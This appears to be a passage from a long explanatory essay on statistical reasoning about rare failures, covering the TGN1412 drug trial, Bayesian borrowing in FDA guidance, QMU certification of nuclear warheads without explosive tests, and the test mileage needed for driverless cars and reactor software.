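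TeGenero had a reason to trust the monkey tests, because monkey CD28 closely resembles human CD28. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later confirmed, in 25 monkeys of two species, that the part of CD28 outside the cell is identical to the human one. TGN1412 also bound to monkey and human T cells to a similar degree, but in the monkey cells it did not trigger the calcium signal that is an early step in activation.

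Later laboratory work traced much of the difference to effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has had before. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys, and TGN1412 made the human cells release large amounts of cytokines. This may not fully explain the difference. *Living in LALA land?* points out that activation also required the stem of the antibody, called the Fc region, to bind receptors on other cells, and that researchers seem to have underestimated this.

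A safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals to the same effect, so it assumes the animals can show the effect at some dose. The monkeys could not, so the figure of 50 mg/kg gave almost no information about how sensitive people would be. TeGenero divided the human equivalent by 160, which looked cautious. It would have had to divide by 16,000 to reach 0.001 mg/kg, and the monkey results gave no reason to choose that number.

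Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. Suppose toxicologists think there is an 80% chance that monkeys share the human mechanism, and assume that a harmful drug would certainly harm the monkeys if they do. The chance of a clean monkey study is then 100% if the drug is safe and 20% if it is harmful, so a clean result cuts the odds of harm to a fifth. Testing more monkeys or giving them higher doses cannot cut the odds further, but evidence about the mechanism can, such as a test of whether monkey T cells respond to the drug at all.

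### New rules for first doses

An expert group appointed by the UK government and led by Professor Gordon Duff concluded that TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies had met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007). The group made 22 recommendations. One was that staff in similar trials should give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear before treating anyone else, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported. The Royal Statistical Society wanted companies to justify the first dose with numbers, state how uncertain the calculation was, and estimate in advance how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose.

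The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007. It asked companies to consider how the drug works, what it targets and whether the test animals are a relevant model. For high-risk drugs, it asked them to use the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) when setting the first dose. If different methods gave different first doses, companies were to start with the lowest unless they could justify another. A Russian programme later restarted human trials of TGN1412, the antibody that had caused cytokine storms in a 2006 London trial, at about a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers had no cytokine storm.

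Later doses can still cause harm after a safe first dose. Sims points out that they must reach the range where the drug acts, and that some drugs have little effect up to a certain dose and then nearly their full effect just above it. She suggests splitting a dose over three days, with 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. In 2016 a volunteer in Rennes, France, died after taking repeated doses of a different drug in a later stage of its trial. The European agency revised its guideline the following year to say more about dose increases and repeated dosing.

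### Human cells in place of animals

Regulators have since begun to rely less on animals. In December 2022, the United States dropped its legal requirement for animal tests before human trials. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, the class that TGN1412 belongs to. It proposed to make more use of human cells, lab-grown miniature organs and computer models, and to consider safety data from people who had already taken a drug in countries with comparable standards. In December 2025, it proposed cutting back long monkey studies for many antibodies.

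Human cells can contain a mechanism that an animal lacks. After the London trial, a team of 20 at the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control took six months to recreate the reaction in human cells. Hopkin (2006), in *New test could weed out dangerous drug trials*, reported that the scientists thought their test might have revealed the danger. But adding TGN1412 to human blood cells in solution caused little reaction, so the team had to fix the antibody to a surface. A laboratory using only the simpler test could have been misled as badly as TeGenero was by its tests in monkeys.

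A new laboratory test also needs a track record. If it correctly flagged ten out of ten antibodies known to cause cytokine storms, the 95% upper bound on the share of such antibodies it misses would still be 26%. A test for cytokine release covers only that one danger, while a study in whole animals may reveal damage to an organ that nobody had thought to examine.

### Borrowing from earlier patients

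Once people have taken a drug, statisticians can use their results in analyzing the next trial, a practice called borrowing. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of Rebyota, a product made from gut bacteria that prevents a recurring bowel infection. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial included data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

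Earlier patients may have been healthier than the new ones, or have taken other medicines, so statisticians often discount them. One way is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

prior ∝ (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × initial prior

The initial prior describes opinion before the old data were collected. Suppose 2 of 200 earlier patients had a serious reaction, and let *θ* be each patient's chance of one. The likelihood is proportional to *θ*²(1 − *θ*)¹⁹⁸. Raising it to the power 0.25 gives *θ*^0.5 × (1 − *θ*)^49.5, which is what 0.5 events in 50 patients would contribute. The rate estimated from the old data is still 1%, but those data have a quarter of the weight.

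When events are this rare, the initial prior also affects the estimate. A uniform Beta(1, 1) prior alone raises it from 1% to 1.5/52, or 2.9%.

The power stays fixed whatever the new trial finds, but with a robust mixture prior, the amount of borrowing depends on the new results. Statisticians combine a prior based on the earlier patients with a vague one, giving each a starting weight. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards whichever prior made the new results more probable. In the table below, the new trial has 50 patients, and the mixture starts with 80% of its weight on the full record of 200 earlier patients and 20% on a uniform prior. The other rows use no initial prior.

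| Estimated rate of serious reactions | 1 event in 50 | 3 events in 50 | 5 events in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients only | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| All patients counted equally | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Power prior with *a* = 0.25 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Robust mixture | 1.2% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| *Final weight on the earlier record (mixture)* | *98%* | *80%* | *18%* |

The mixture gives the earlier patients almost no weight after five events, but it is much less robust after three. The earlier record then keeps its full 80% weight, and the estimate is only about half the observed rate, even though the observed rate is six times the earlier one. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its probability over every rate from 0 to 100%, so it gives three events a probability of only about 2%, no higher than the earlier record does. Restricting the uniform prior to rates below 20% would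 reduce the weight on the earlier record to about 45%.

Statisticians call such a disagreement between old and new results prior-data conflict, and they can measure it by calculating how unlikely the new results would be if the prior were right. Based on the earlier record, three or more events should occur in only 2.6% of trials of this size, and five or more in about one trial in 700.

Statisticians express how much a prior can influence the result as a number of patients, called its effective sample size. For a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, this is usually *a* + *b* (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). The power prior above is equivalent to 50 patients, so in a trial of 50 it supplies half the information. A mixture prior has no single effective sample size because its influence depends on the trial's results. The FDA therefore wants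 to see the effective sample size across the plausible range of results, including the average and the maximum.

### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical models handle several groups at once, such as patients with related cancers or in different regions. They treat the true effects in the groups as draws from a common distribution and estimate from the data how widely those effects vary. Each group's estimate is then a weighted average of its own result and the overall one. In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own result is

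*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects between groups and *s* is the standard error of the group's own result.

Suppose a drug raises a liver enzyme by 4 units on average across all groups but by 14 in one of them, with a standard error of 4. If *τ* is 2, that group's own result gets a weight of 0.2 and its estimate drops to 6. If *τ* is 4, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 9. With only three or four groups, the data provide little information about *τ*, so the group's estimate depends heavily on the prior for *τ*.

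These models assume that the groups are exchangeable. The FDA explains this with a thought experiment: if someone revealed the groups' results but hid their names, the results would not help anyone guess which group was which. The assumption fails if, for example, only some patients' tumours carry the molecule that the drug attacks. It would also have failed for TGN1412, because a model that treated monkeys and people as exchangeable would have pulled the estimated human risk towards the low risk seen in monkeys.

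### What the FDA asks sponsors to document

In its January 2026 draft guidance, the FDA asks the sponsor (the company responsible for a trial) to fix the prior before the trial starts and justify it in the protocol. A sponsor that wants to borrow earlier data has to explain why the trial would not be feasible without them and why they are relevant. It should describe every source it used or left out, give its reasons, and include evidence that casts doubt on the drug. The FDA prefers data on individual patients to published summaries, because reviewers can then check how similar the earlier patients are to the new ones.

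The sponsor should also explain how much it discounts the old data and why, and report the effective sample size. It should simulate what would happen if the old and new results conflicted, including the case where the drug has no effect. After the trial, it should show how the results change under other reasonable priors and with different amounts of borrowing.

The FDA's discussion of trials in children shows why it wants this detail. If a sponsor gave adult results full weight in a children's trial, the adult data alone would often meet the usual standard of success, and the children's results could hardly change the conclusion. The FDA suggests a prior centred on a benefit similar to the adults' but with a wider spread.

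In its formal notice, the FDA (2026) invited comments by 13 March 2026, before starting work on a final version. It appears not to have finalised the guidance yet, and even the final version would not be binding.

### The case against borrowing

Borrowing favourable results from an earlier trial makes it easier for a useless drug to pass. In a conventional trial, regulators usually limit the chance of this to 2.5%. Suppose an earlier trial of the same size found a benefit of two standard errors, and the new trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. If the drug does nothing, borrowing the earlier trial at a quarter of its weight raises the chance of a false success to 4.5%, and borrowing it at full weight raises it to 22%.

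Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, replies that regulators are limiting the wrong quantity. The 2.5% is the chance of a positive result if the drug does nothing, but a regulator needs to know the chance that the drug does nothing given a positive result. If one drug in ten works and trials detect 80% of those that do, 22% of positive results will be false even if every trial keeps to the 2.5% limit. The FDA also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a sponsor has borrowed. A sponsor borrows because it believes the earlier benefit is relevant, so judging the prior only on the assumption that the drug has no benefit contradicts the reason for borrowing. Methods such as the mixture prior also borrow less when the new results are close to zero.

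Harrell is right about what the 2.5% means, but his alternative, the Bayesian error rate, depends on the prior. He writes that this rate is correct by definition if the reviewer shares the prior used in the analysis, and a sceptical reviewer may not. By asking for simulations of a drug with no effect, the FDA keeps a weaker form of the older check.

In safety assessment, underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the table above, every method of borrowing lowered the estimated rate of serious reactions, because the earlier patients had fewer of them. If the new patients really are more vulnerable, borrowing makes it take longer to find that out.

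Critics also worry that sponsors will choose the old studies that suit them. If a company ran five equally large trials of a useless drug and borrowed only the one with the best result, that trial would on average show a benefit of about 1.2 standard errors. A power prior would not correct this bias, because it reduces the chosen study's weight but not its inflated estimate. Like TeGenero's safety factor, this discount makes the result look more cautious without correcting the flaw in the underlying evidence.

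The FDA responds by making sponsors set their criteria for including studies before they search for them, and account for every study they exclude. It adds that choosing the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the trials they will borrow from can help. Sponsors can do this for a phase 2 trial that is still running, but not for trials whose results they have already seen.

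## Nuclear warheads without explosive tests

Since the United States stopped exploding nuclear warheads in tests in 1992, the laboratories responsible for them have had no way to correct a poor forecast as a drug company can once people start taking its drug. Before then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, confidence in the stockpile relied heavily on designers who had seen successful tests, and new designers needed tests for their training. The heads of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories must now report to the government every year on the condition of each type of warhead and whether an explosive test is needed to be sure of it.

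A warhead type that passed its tests decades ago is now partly a new system. Most warheads had a design life of about 20 years, and by 2006 many were close to 30. Their materials age, sometimes abruptly. Replacement parts may differ from the originals because workers built each warhead largely by hand and the factories have since dismantled some of the production lines.

The moratorium still held in late 2026, but it was under strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that the country planned to resume them, and it still had not done so eleven months later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia has made a similar threat, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal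 to ratify test ban treaty*. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. US officials accuse China and Russia of secret, very small tests, which nobody has independently confirmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026) describes another reason some Americans want to test, which is to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear explosion.

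### The evidence that remains

The laboratories have records of nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests. These records are less informative than one would expect from so many tests, because the tests covered many designs and mostly measured overall results, such as the size of the explosion. Engineers also cannot test the exploding part of a warhead piece by piece, because the pieces interact strongly and some of them work only at temperatures and pressures that nobody can produce outside a nuclear explosion.

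Experiments without a nuclear explosion provide some of the missing evidence. Scientists shock materials with conventional explosives, gas guns and lasers, then extrapolate to the harsher conditions inside a warhead. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by nuclear-news, reports that a company is building a fusion facility in New Mexico to expose weapon parts to some of those stresses. Its developers expect it to open by 2030. Computer simulations link the results of these experiments to those of the old tests. Designers decide which possible failures to simulate and whether to believe the results.

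JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed this work in 2004. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, concluded that the test records held too little data for ordinary statistics and would still hold too little if testing resumed. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that one design fails at most 1% of the time would take about 300 explosions of that design without a failure, a quarter of all the tests the United States has carried out. The moratorium removed a valuable source of evidence, but the warheads' reliability had never been statistically proven, even before testing stopped.

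The old tests can, however, show how often the designers were wrong. After informal conversations with laboratory staff, Eardley and colleagues estimated that about 24 of the 1,200 tests, or 2%, surprised the experts, either because the explosion was smaller than expected or because nobody expected one. They wanted such a figure because official estimates can be far too confident. NASA once put the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash at one in 100,000, but the actual rate was between one and two in 100.

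They thought that 2% probably overstated the risk of human error for the modern stockpile, because designers had tested and analysed its warheads more carefully than earlier ones. The figure could also understate the risk, because the experts it was based on could use recent explosive tests to correct their mistakes, while their successors judge ageing warheads without that feedback.

### Gates, cliffs and margins

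In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began developing a common method for weighing this evidence, called Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU). *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2003) describes the basic procedure. Experts draw up a watch list of the factors most critical to a warhead's performance. For each one, they estimate how far it is from the point of failure (the margin, *M*) and how wrong that estimate could be (the uncertainty, *U*). They can be confident in the warhead if *M*/*U* is significantly greater than 1 for every factor on the list.

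Eardley and colleagues explain the terms with a petrol engine. A spark of energy *x* ignites the fuel in a cylinder, and the burning fuel releases energy *R*. If the spark is strong, small changes in *x* hardly affect *R*, since the fuel burns either way. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not ignite. *R* rises steeply with *x* over a narrow range between these two cases, and engineers call this range a cliff. The threshold is the spark energy at which *R* just reaches the minimum the engine needs.

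Engineers usually estimate the error in a result by multiplying the error in each input by the slope of the curve at the expected value:

error in *R* ≈ slope × error in *x*

For a strong spark the slope is almost zero, so this formula predicts almost no error, however close the cliff is. QMU instead treats ignition as a gate that the engine either passes or fails, and measures the distance to the threshold. A nuclear explosion is a sequence of such stages, each of which must set off the next.

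### One spark, several ratios

Suppose that a spark normally has 8 units of energy, the threshold is 3, and the total uncertainty is 2. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a later review that Congress requested, defines the margin as the distance between the two best estimates:

*M* = 8 − 3 = 5, so *M*/*U* = 5/2 = 2.5

Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before calling the remainder a margin:

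*M* = 8 − 2 − 3 = 3, so *M*/*U* = 3/2 = 1.5

The second ratio is always 1 less than the first. The engine passes if the first ratio is above 1, which is the same as the second being above 0, so the two definitions agree on whether it passes. But a ratio of 1.5 means a narrow margin under the first definition and a comfortable one under the second. Eardley and colleagues point out that their definition is only a convention.

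The uncertainty *U* also has several definitions. The spark energy and the threshold are both uncertain, and the National Research Council adds the two uncertainties. Raboin's *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (2013), a guide for newcomers at Livermore, instead takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total because independent errors partly cancel. Assessors can also set *U* at one standard deviation or at two. The next table applies these choices to Raboin's worked example, which has a nominal value of 8, a threshold of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each.

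| How assessors calculate *U* | *U* | *M*/*U* without subtracting *U* from *M* | *M*/*U* after subtracting *U* from *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, root of summed squares | 1.41 | 3.54 | 2.54 |
| One standard deviation, simple sum | 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Two standard deviations, root of summed squares | 2.83 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| Two standard deviations, simple sum | 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

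All eight ratios describe the same device. If the two quantities are independent and normally distributed, its chance of failing at this gate is about one in 5,000.

### Why the tails matter

The required ratio depends on the shape of the distribution. If *U* is a hard limit on the error, any positive distance beyond it is enough. If *U* is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, Eardley and colleagues calculate that a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8% assurance. Their definition subtracts *U* from the distance to the threshold before taking the ratio, so a ratio of 2 puts the threshold three standard deviations away. Without that subtraction, a ratio of 2 gives 97.7%.

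Some distributions have long tails, so very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The Lorentzian distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve but falls away more slowly. It has no standard deviation, so the table uses the horizontal distance from the curve's centre to the point where it falls to half its peak height as *U*. The table also uses an exactly known threshold to keep the comparison simple.

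| *M*/*U* without subtracting *U* from *M* | *M*/*U* after subtracting *U* from *M* | Chance of failure, normal | Chance of failure, Lorentzian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 11 | 10 | Practically zero | 3% |

The threshold would have to be about 236 times *U* away for the Lorentzian to match the normal distribution's 0.13%. A long tail represents the chance that something is broken. For example, a spark plug whose energy varies by 5% from spark to spark may also have a cracked insulator, which measuring the variation more precisely will not reveal.

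For the nuclear parts of a warhead, the laboratories do not have enough data to measure the shape of the tails, so they estimate it from simulations and judgement. Eardley and colleagues found ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes they saw. Those ratios are reassuring if the tails are short, but one cannot infer the length of the tails from the ratios.

### One device in ten fails, or one chance in ten that all fail

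The ratio also does not show where the uncertainty comes from. The National Research Council illustrates this with two invented scenarios. In Scenario A, loose manufacturing makes the devices differ, and 10% of them will fail. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 90% chance that every device works and a 10% chance that every device fails.

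A single device has a 90% chance of working in both scenarios. Using two raises the chance that at least one works to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, in Scenario A. In Scenario B the chance stays at 90%, because the second device fails whenever the first does. The uncertainty is aleatory in Scenario A and epistemic in Scenario B, but *M*/*U* does not distinguish between them. If *U* is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a 90% chance of success gives a ratio of 1.28 in both scenarios.

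One successful test explosion would also be more informative in Scenario B, where it would show that every device works, than in Scenario A, where it would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the stockpile. A ban on testing therefore deprives assessors of the most information when their main doubt is about physics that all the warheads share.

The Council suggests stating both the share of devices that will work and the probability that this share is correct. In Scenario A, it is almost certain that 90% will work. In Scenario B, there is a 90% probability that all will work and a 10% probability that none will. The Council says real uncertainties usually mix both kinds, which are hard to separate. It also thinks separating them matters little when the margin is large compared with the total uncertainty.

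### Simulations fitted to old tests

Most estimates of *M* and *U* come from computer simulations, and the National Research Council found serious gaps in them. The programs left out some physical processes that scientists already thought could be important, and treated others crudely. Even the largest computers could not run the best models in enough detail. The laboratories concentrated on varying the inputs to see how much the results changed, which reveals little about errors in the program itself. They also chose which inputs to vary and how far, and the Council expected that varying more inputs would almost certainly widen the range of results. An estimate of *U* that leaves inputs out is therefore probably too small, which makes *M*/*U* too high.

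Where scientists did not understand the physics in detail, the programs contained four adjustable numbers, known as knobs. Users set the knobs to make the simulation match important features of past explosions, and then often judged its accuracy by comparing it with past explosions.

A program's match to old nuclear tests can be very weak evidence if its settings were adjusted to fit them. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any four points on a graph, whatever process produced them. If a program could match the old tests about as easily with wrong physics as with right physics, the likelihood ratio of the match is close to 1. Stronger evidence would be predicting a test that nobody used to adjust the settings, or reproducing many different tests with the same settings, which leaves less room to hide errors through adjustment. GAO lists a 2010 milestone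 in the government's plans for assessing whether a consistent set of models could reproduce the full data from a representative group of tests.

The simulations may also be unable to predict some behaviour exactly if tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones, as they can in the weather. Eardley and colleagues say nobody knows how far this happens in warheads, because the United States never repeated the same test often enough to find out. If it does happen, better measurements will reduce *U* only up to a point.

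### Disagreement between the laboratories

In principle, QMU gave the laboratories a common language, but Eardley and colleagues heard several incompatible accounts of what it was. Some designers feared that QMU would replace expert judgement, while others thought it depended on such judgement. A year later, GAO found that the founding paper had never defined how large a margin must be to "significantly" exceed the uncertainty. Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode, although its staff said the scientific support for their way of combining uncertainties was limited. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate one, partly because military customers might think the method was more formal than it was.

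The two laboratories also said that Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear components, did not use QMU, because it could test them hundreds of times and rely on ordinary statistics. Sandia replied that it had used its own version for years. It could not afford enough tests to rely on statistics alone, and it also had to vouch for how parts would perform in a nuclear explosion, conditions it could not reproduce.

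The National Research Council later found that the laboratories still had not agreed whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. For a normal distribution, and without subtracting *U* from the margin, a ratio of 3 means a chance of failure of about one in 740 if *U* is one standard deviation, and about one in a billion if it is two.

The laboratories also had no way to combine the gates into one probability for the whole warhead. They told GAO that they did not try to, and only checked that each margin exceeded its uncertainty. If a device had to pass ten independent gates, each with a 0.13% chance of failure, it would fail about 1.3% of the time. If the failures had a common cause, the figure could be as low as 0.13%. Any failure mode missing from the watch list would add to either figure, and the Council found the list of gates incomplete.

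### How the laboratories and reviewers replied

The government agency in charge of the warheads said that GAO had exaggerated the differences and that QMU was already working. The agency and Livermore also argued that an answer is more credible if two laboratories reach it by different methods. The National Research Council partly agreed. It wanted the laboratories to keep trying different ways of estimating uncertainty but to adopt the same definitions.

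That is a reasonable compromise, since two laboratories' results can't be compared if their ratios mean different things. But agreement between them is weaker evidence if both have tuned their computer programs to the same past explosive tests, because their answers are then not independent.

Eardley and colleagues accepted that QMU cannot rule out failures that nobody has thought of, but warned that this objection could be used to block anything short of new explosions. In their view, designers understood nearly everything about warheads at least qualitatively, and the greater danger was that they would retire without passing on what they knew. This reply is a persuasive reason to keep working without tests but a less persuasive reason for confidence, because the test records include about 24 surprises to experts who also thought they understood their designs.

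The best practical evidence for QMU in the review is a single case in which the method revealed a component with an unsatisfactory ratio, and engineers planned a design change that would greatly increase it while making another part slightly worse. Laboratories can use QMU to find weak points and direct money to them even if the ratios are poor estimates of probability. They can also use it to track one warhead over time, since a falling ratio indicates that a part needs replacing, provided the laboratory keeps its definitions the same.

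However, increasing a margin can make matters worse if the change takes the design further from anything tested. In the spark example, raising the margin from 5 to 7 would reduce the unsubtracted ratio from 2.5 to 2 if the uncertainty rose from 2 to 3.5. Replacing old parts involves a similar trade-off. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) object in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the push for new plutonium cores addresses a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. If they are right, new cores would add the uncertainty of a new manufacturing process for little gain in margin.

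### Approving a design that nobody has exploded

The National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could, in principle, certify a new warhead without exploding one if it was close enough to designs that had passed tests and if quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) was more mature. The council's *QMU and the RRW Program* applies this conclusion to a proposed replacement warhead that the government later cancelled. It notes that the United States used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first, and that wartime designers had predicted explosive yields to within a factor of two. This precedent shows that theory and component experiments can be enough, but an error of a factor of two would not be acceptable today.

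The Council set several conditions. The new design should preferably lie between two tested designs instead of beyond them, and any change should move it away from the cliffs. The ratios should be above about 3. Assessors must consider all the margins together, because a change that makes the intended explosion more certain can reduce the margin against an accidental one. Experts from outside the project should check the work using their own simulation programs while the design can still be changed.

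There was no accepted measure of closeness, the central condition. The Council suggested adapting statistical measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which judges the size of a difference relative to the usual variation. But any such measure covers only the features chosen for it. In the TGN1412 case, for example, monkeys matched people on the drug's receptor but differed in which cells carried it.

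The Council proposed checking any definition of "close enough" by applying it to past warheads that had behaved unexpectedly. Under a good definition, those designs should be far from earlier successes. The Council also recommended experiments that should produce abnormal behaviour if the designers' understanding is correct. Seeing the predicted abnormality would be stronger evidence for that understanding than another normal result, which a wrong theory might predict equally well.

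The question has become more pressing now that the Trump administration has lifted earlier restrictions on developing new warheads. One purpose of the fusion facility in New Mexico is to check that new designs work as intended.

### Later practice at Livermore

By 2013 Livermore had settled some of the disputed definitions, at least in its training material. According to Raboin, its assessors customarily set *U* at one standard deviation, combine independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and do not subtract *U* from *M*. They assess each failure mode under the worst conditions the warhead might meet, such as the lowest temperature. They also add an allowance for simulation errors and unknown problems. A ratio of *M* to *U* above 3 indicates high confidence, and one below 2 calls for more detailed analysis.

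The guide still contains a mistake about what the ratio means. Raboin draws the threshold and the nominal value as two bell curves and says that the area where they overlap equals the probability of failure. In his example the overlap is 1.2%, but the actual probability that the nominal value falls below the threshold is 0.02%, about 60 times smaller, so the mistake exaggerates the risk. The National Research Council had already warned that overlap has no obvious relation to confidence that a device will pass a gate.

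Livermore and Los Alamos report their ratios every year, but the military also receives a reliability figure for each complete weapon. Sandia calculates it from test data on the non-nuclear parts. There are too few data to calculate one for the nuclear part, as there were before the moratorium. Raboin writes that the laboratories simply assert a reliability of 1.0 for that part.

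## Reactor protection software and driverless cars

Engineers can test software and cars freely, unlike nuclear warheads, but they need a very large number of tests to show that failures are rare enough. Reactor protection software shuts down a nuclear reactor when, for example, its temperature passes a safe limit, and it must almost never fail to do so. A driverless car should kill fewer people than human drivers do, and in the United States there is about one death for every 90 million miles driven. Tests of practical length seldom reveal failures this rare, so assessors have to add evidence from earlier products or from how engineers designed and checked the new one.

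### How many tests would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as people. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives the distance without a death that 95% confidence requires:

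*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only putting a limit on it, would require observing about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

For software with a target probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 10,000, the same formula gives a test length of about 30,000 demands without a failure. Real emergencies are far too rare to provide that many, so engineers simulate them. If each simulation took ten minutes, 30,000 would take about seven months. Testing for a target of one in 100,000 would take nearly six years.

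When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. If nobody had died in any crash involving these cars, we could be 94.8% confident that they are at least as safe as the average US driver in 2013.

However, the record does not settle the question. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its figures imply about three crashes causing either, against 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. RAND's human death rate covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five urban areas with little snow.

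There are enough data on less severe crashes. Waymo finds that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road safety group, studied about 50 million of the earlier driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage.

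### Reasoning from the worst prior

A complete prior distribution, such as a Beta prior, requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible pfd, and the evidence rarely supports so much detail. When a test produces no failures, the unsupported detail can determine the result.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most one in 100,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer, and the assessor claims no more than that answer allows.

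Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that software will handle its next *m* demands correctly. The assessor divides the range of possible pfds, from 0 to 1, into intervals and gives interval *i* a probability *pᵢ*. Salako and Muhammad prove that the search can ignore every prior except those that put all of an interval's probability on a single point, *xᵢ*. After *k* demands without a failure, the problem is to choose the points that minimise

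Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*)^(*k* + *m*) / Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*)^*k*

The denominator is the chance of passing the first *k* demands, and the numerator is the chance of passing those and the next *m* as well. The solution depends on a single pfd, *y*\*, that attracts the probability. Each interval below *y*\* has its probability at its upper end, each interval above has it at its lower end, and the interval containing *y*\* has it exactly there. The minimum itself is

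(1 − *y*\*)^*m* × (*k* + *m*)/*k*

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most one in 100,000, and the software then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. What is the worst-case chance that it handles the next 10,000? The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000, where the chance of passing 10,000 demands is *a* = 0.99999^10,000 = 0.905. It puts the other 10% at *y*\*, where that chance is an unknown number *u*. Since *k* and *m* are equal, the minimum is 2*u*, and it must also equal the ratio above:

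2*u* = (0.9*a*² + 0.1*u*²) / (0.9*a* + 0.1*u*)

The solution is *u* = 0.44, so the worst-case chance is 0.88. The corresponding *y*\* is about one in 12,000. Comparing this value with two others shows why it is the worst place for the remaining 10%.

| Pfd for the remaining 10% | Chance of passing the first 10,000 demands | Probability left there afterwards | Chance of passing the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
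| 1 in 50,000 | 82% | 9.1% | 0.897 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 44% | 5.1% | 0.881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | Practically zero | 0.905 |

Software that fails once in 1,000 demands would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the clean record rules it out. Software that fails once in 50,000 would probably have passed, but it is also likely to pass the next 10,000. The greatest danger comes from software with a failure rate between these, which has a fair chance of passing the test and then failing soon afterwards.

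The result depends heavily on the first belief. If the assessor is 90% sure only of a pfd of one in 10,000, the same test gives a worst-case chance of 0.36. A uniform prior gives 10,001/20,001, or 0.50, whatever the assessor knows about the software. The uniform prior is therefore too pessimistic for an assessor who can justify the stronger belief, and more optimistic than the worst case under the weaker one.

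Testing has a limited effect in the first example. Before any tests, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of software always fails, which gives a chance of 0.9 × 0.905, or 0.81. The 10,000 demands raise this to 0.88, but even an unlimited number could not raise it above 0.905, because the assessor has not stated any belief that the pfd is better than one in 100,000. If the assessor can also justify some probability that the software has no faults, this limit no longer applies, and the worst-case chance approaches 1 as failure-free demands accumulate.

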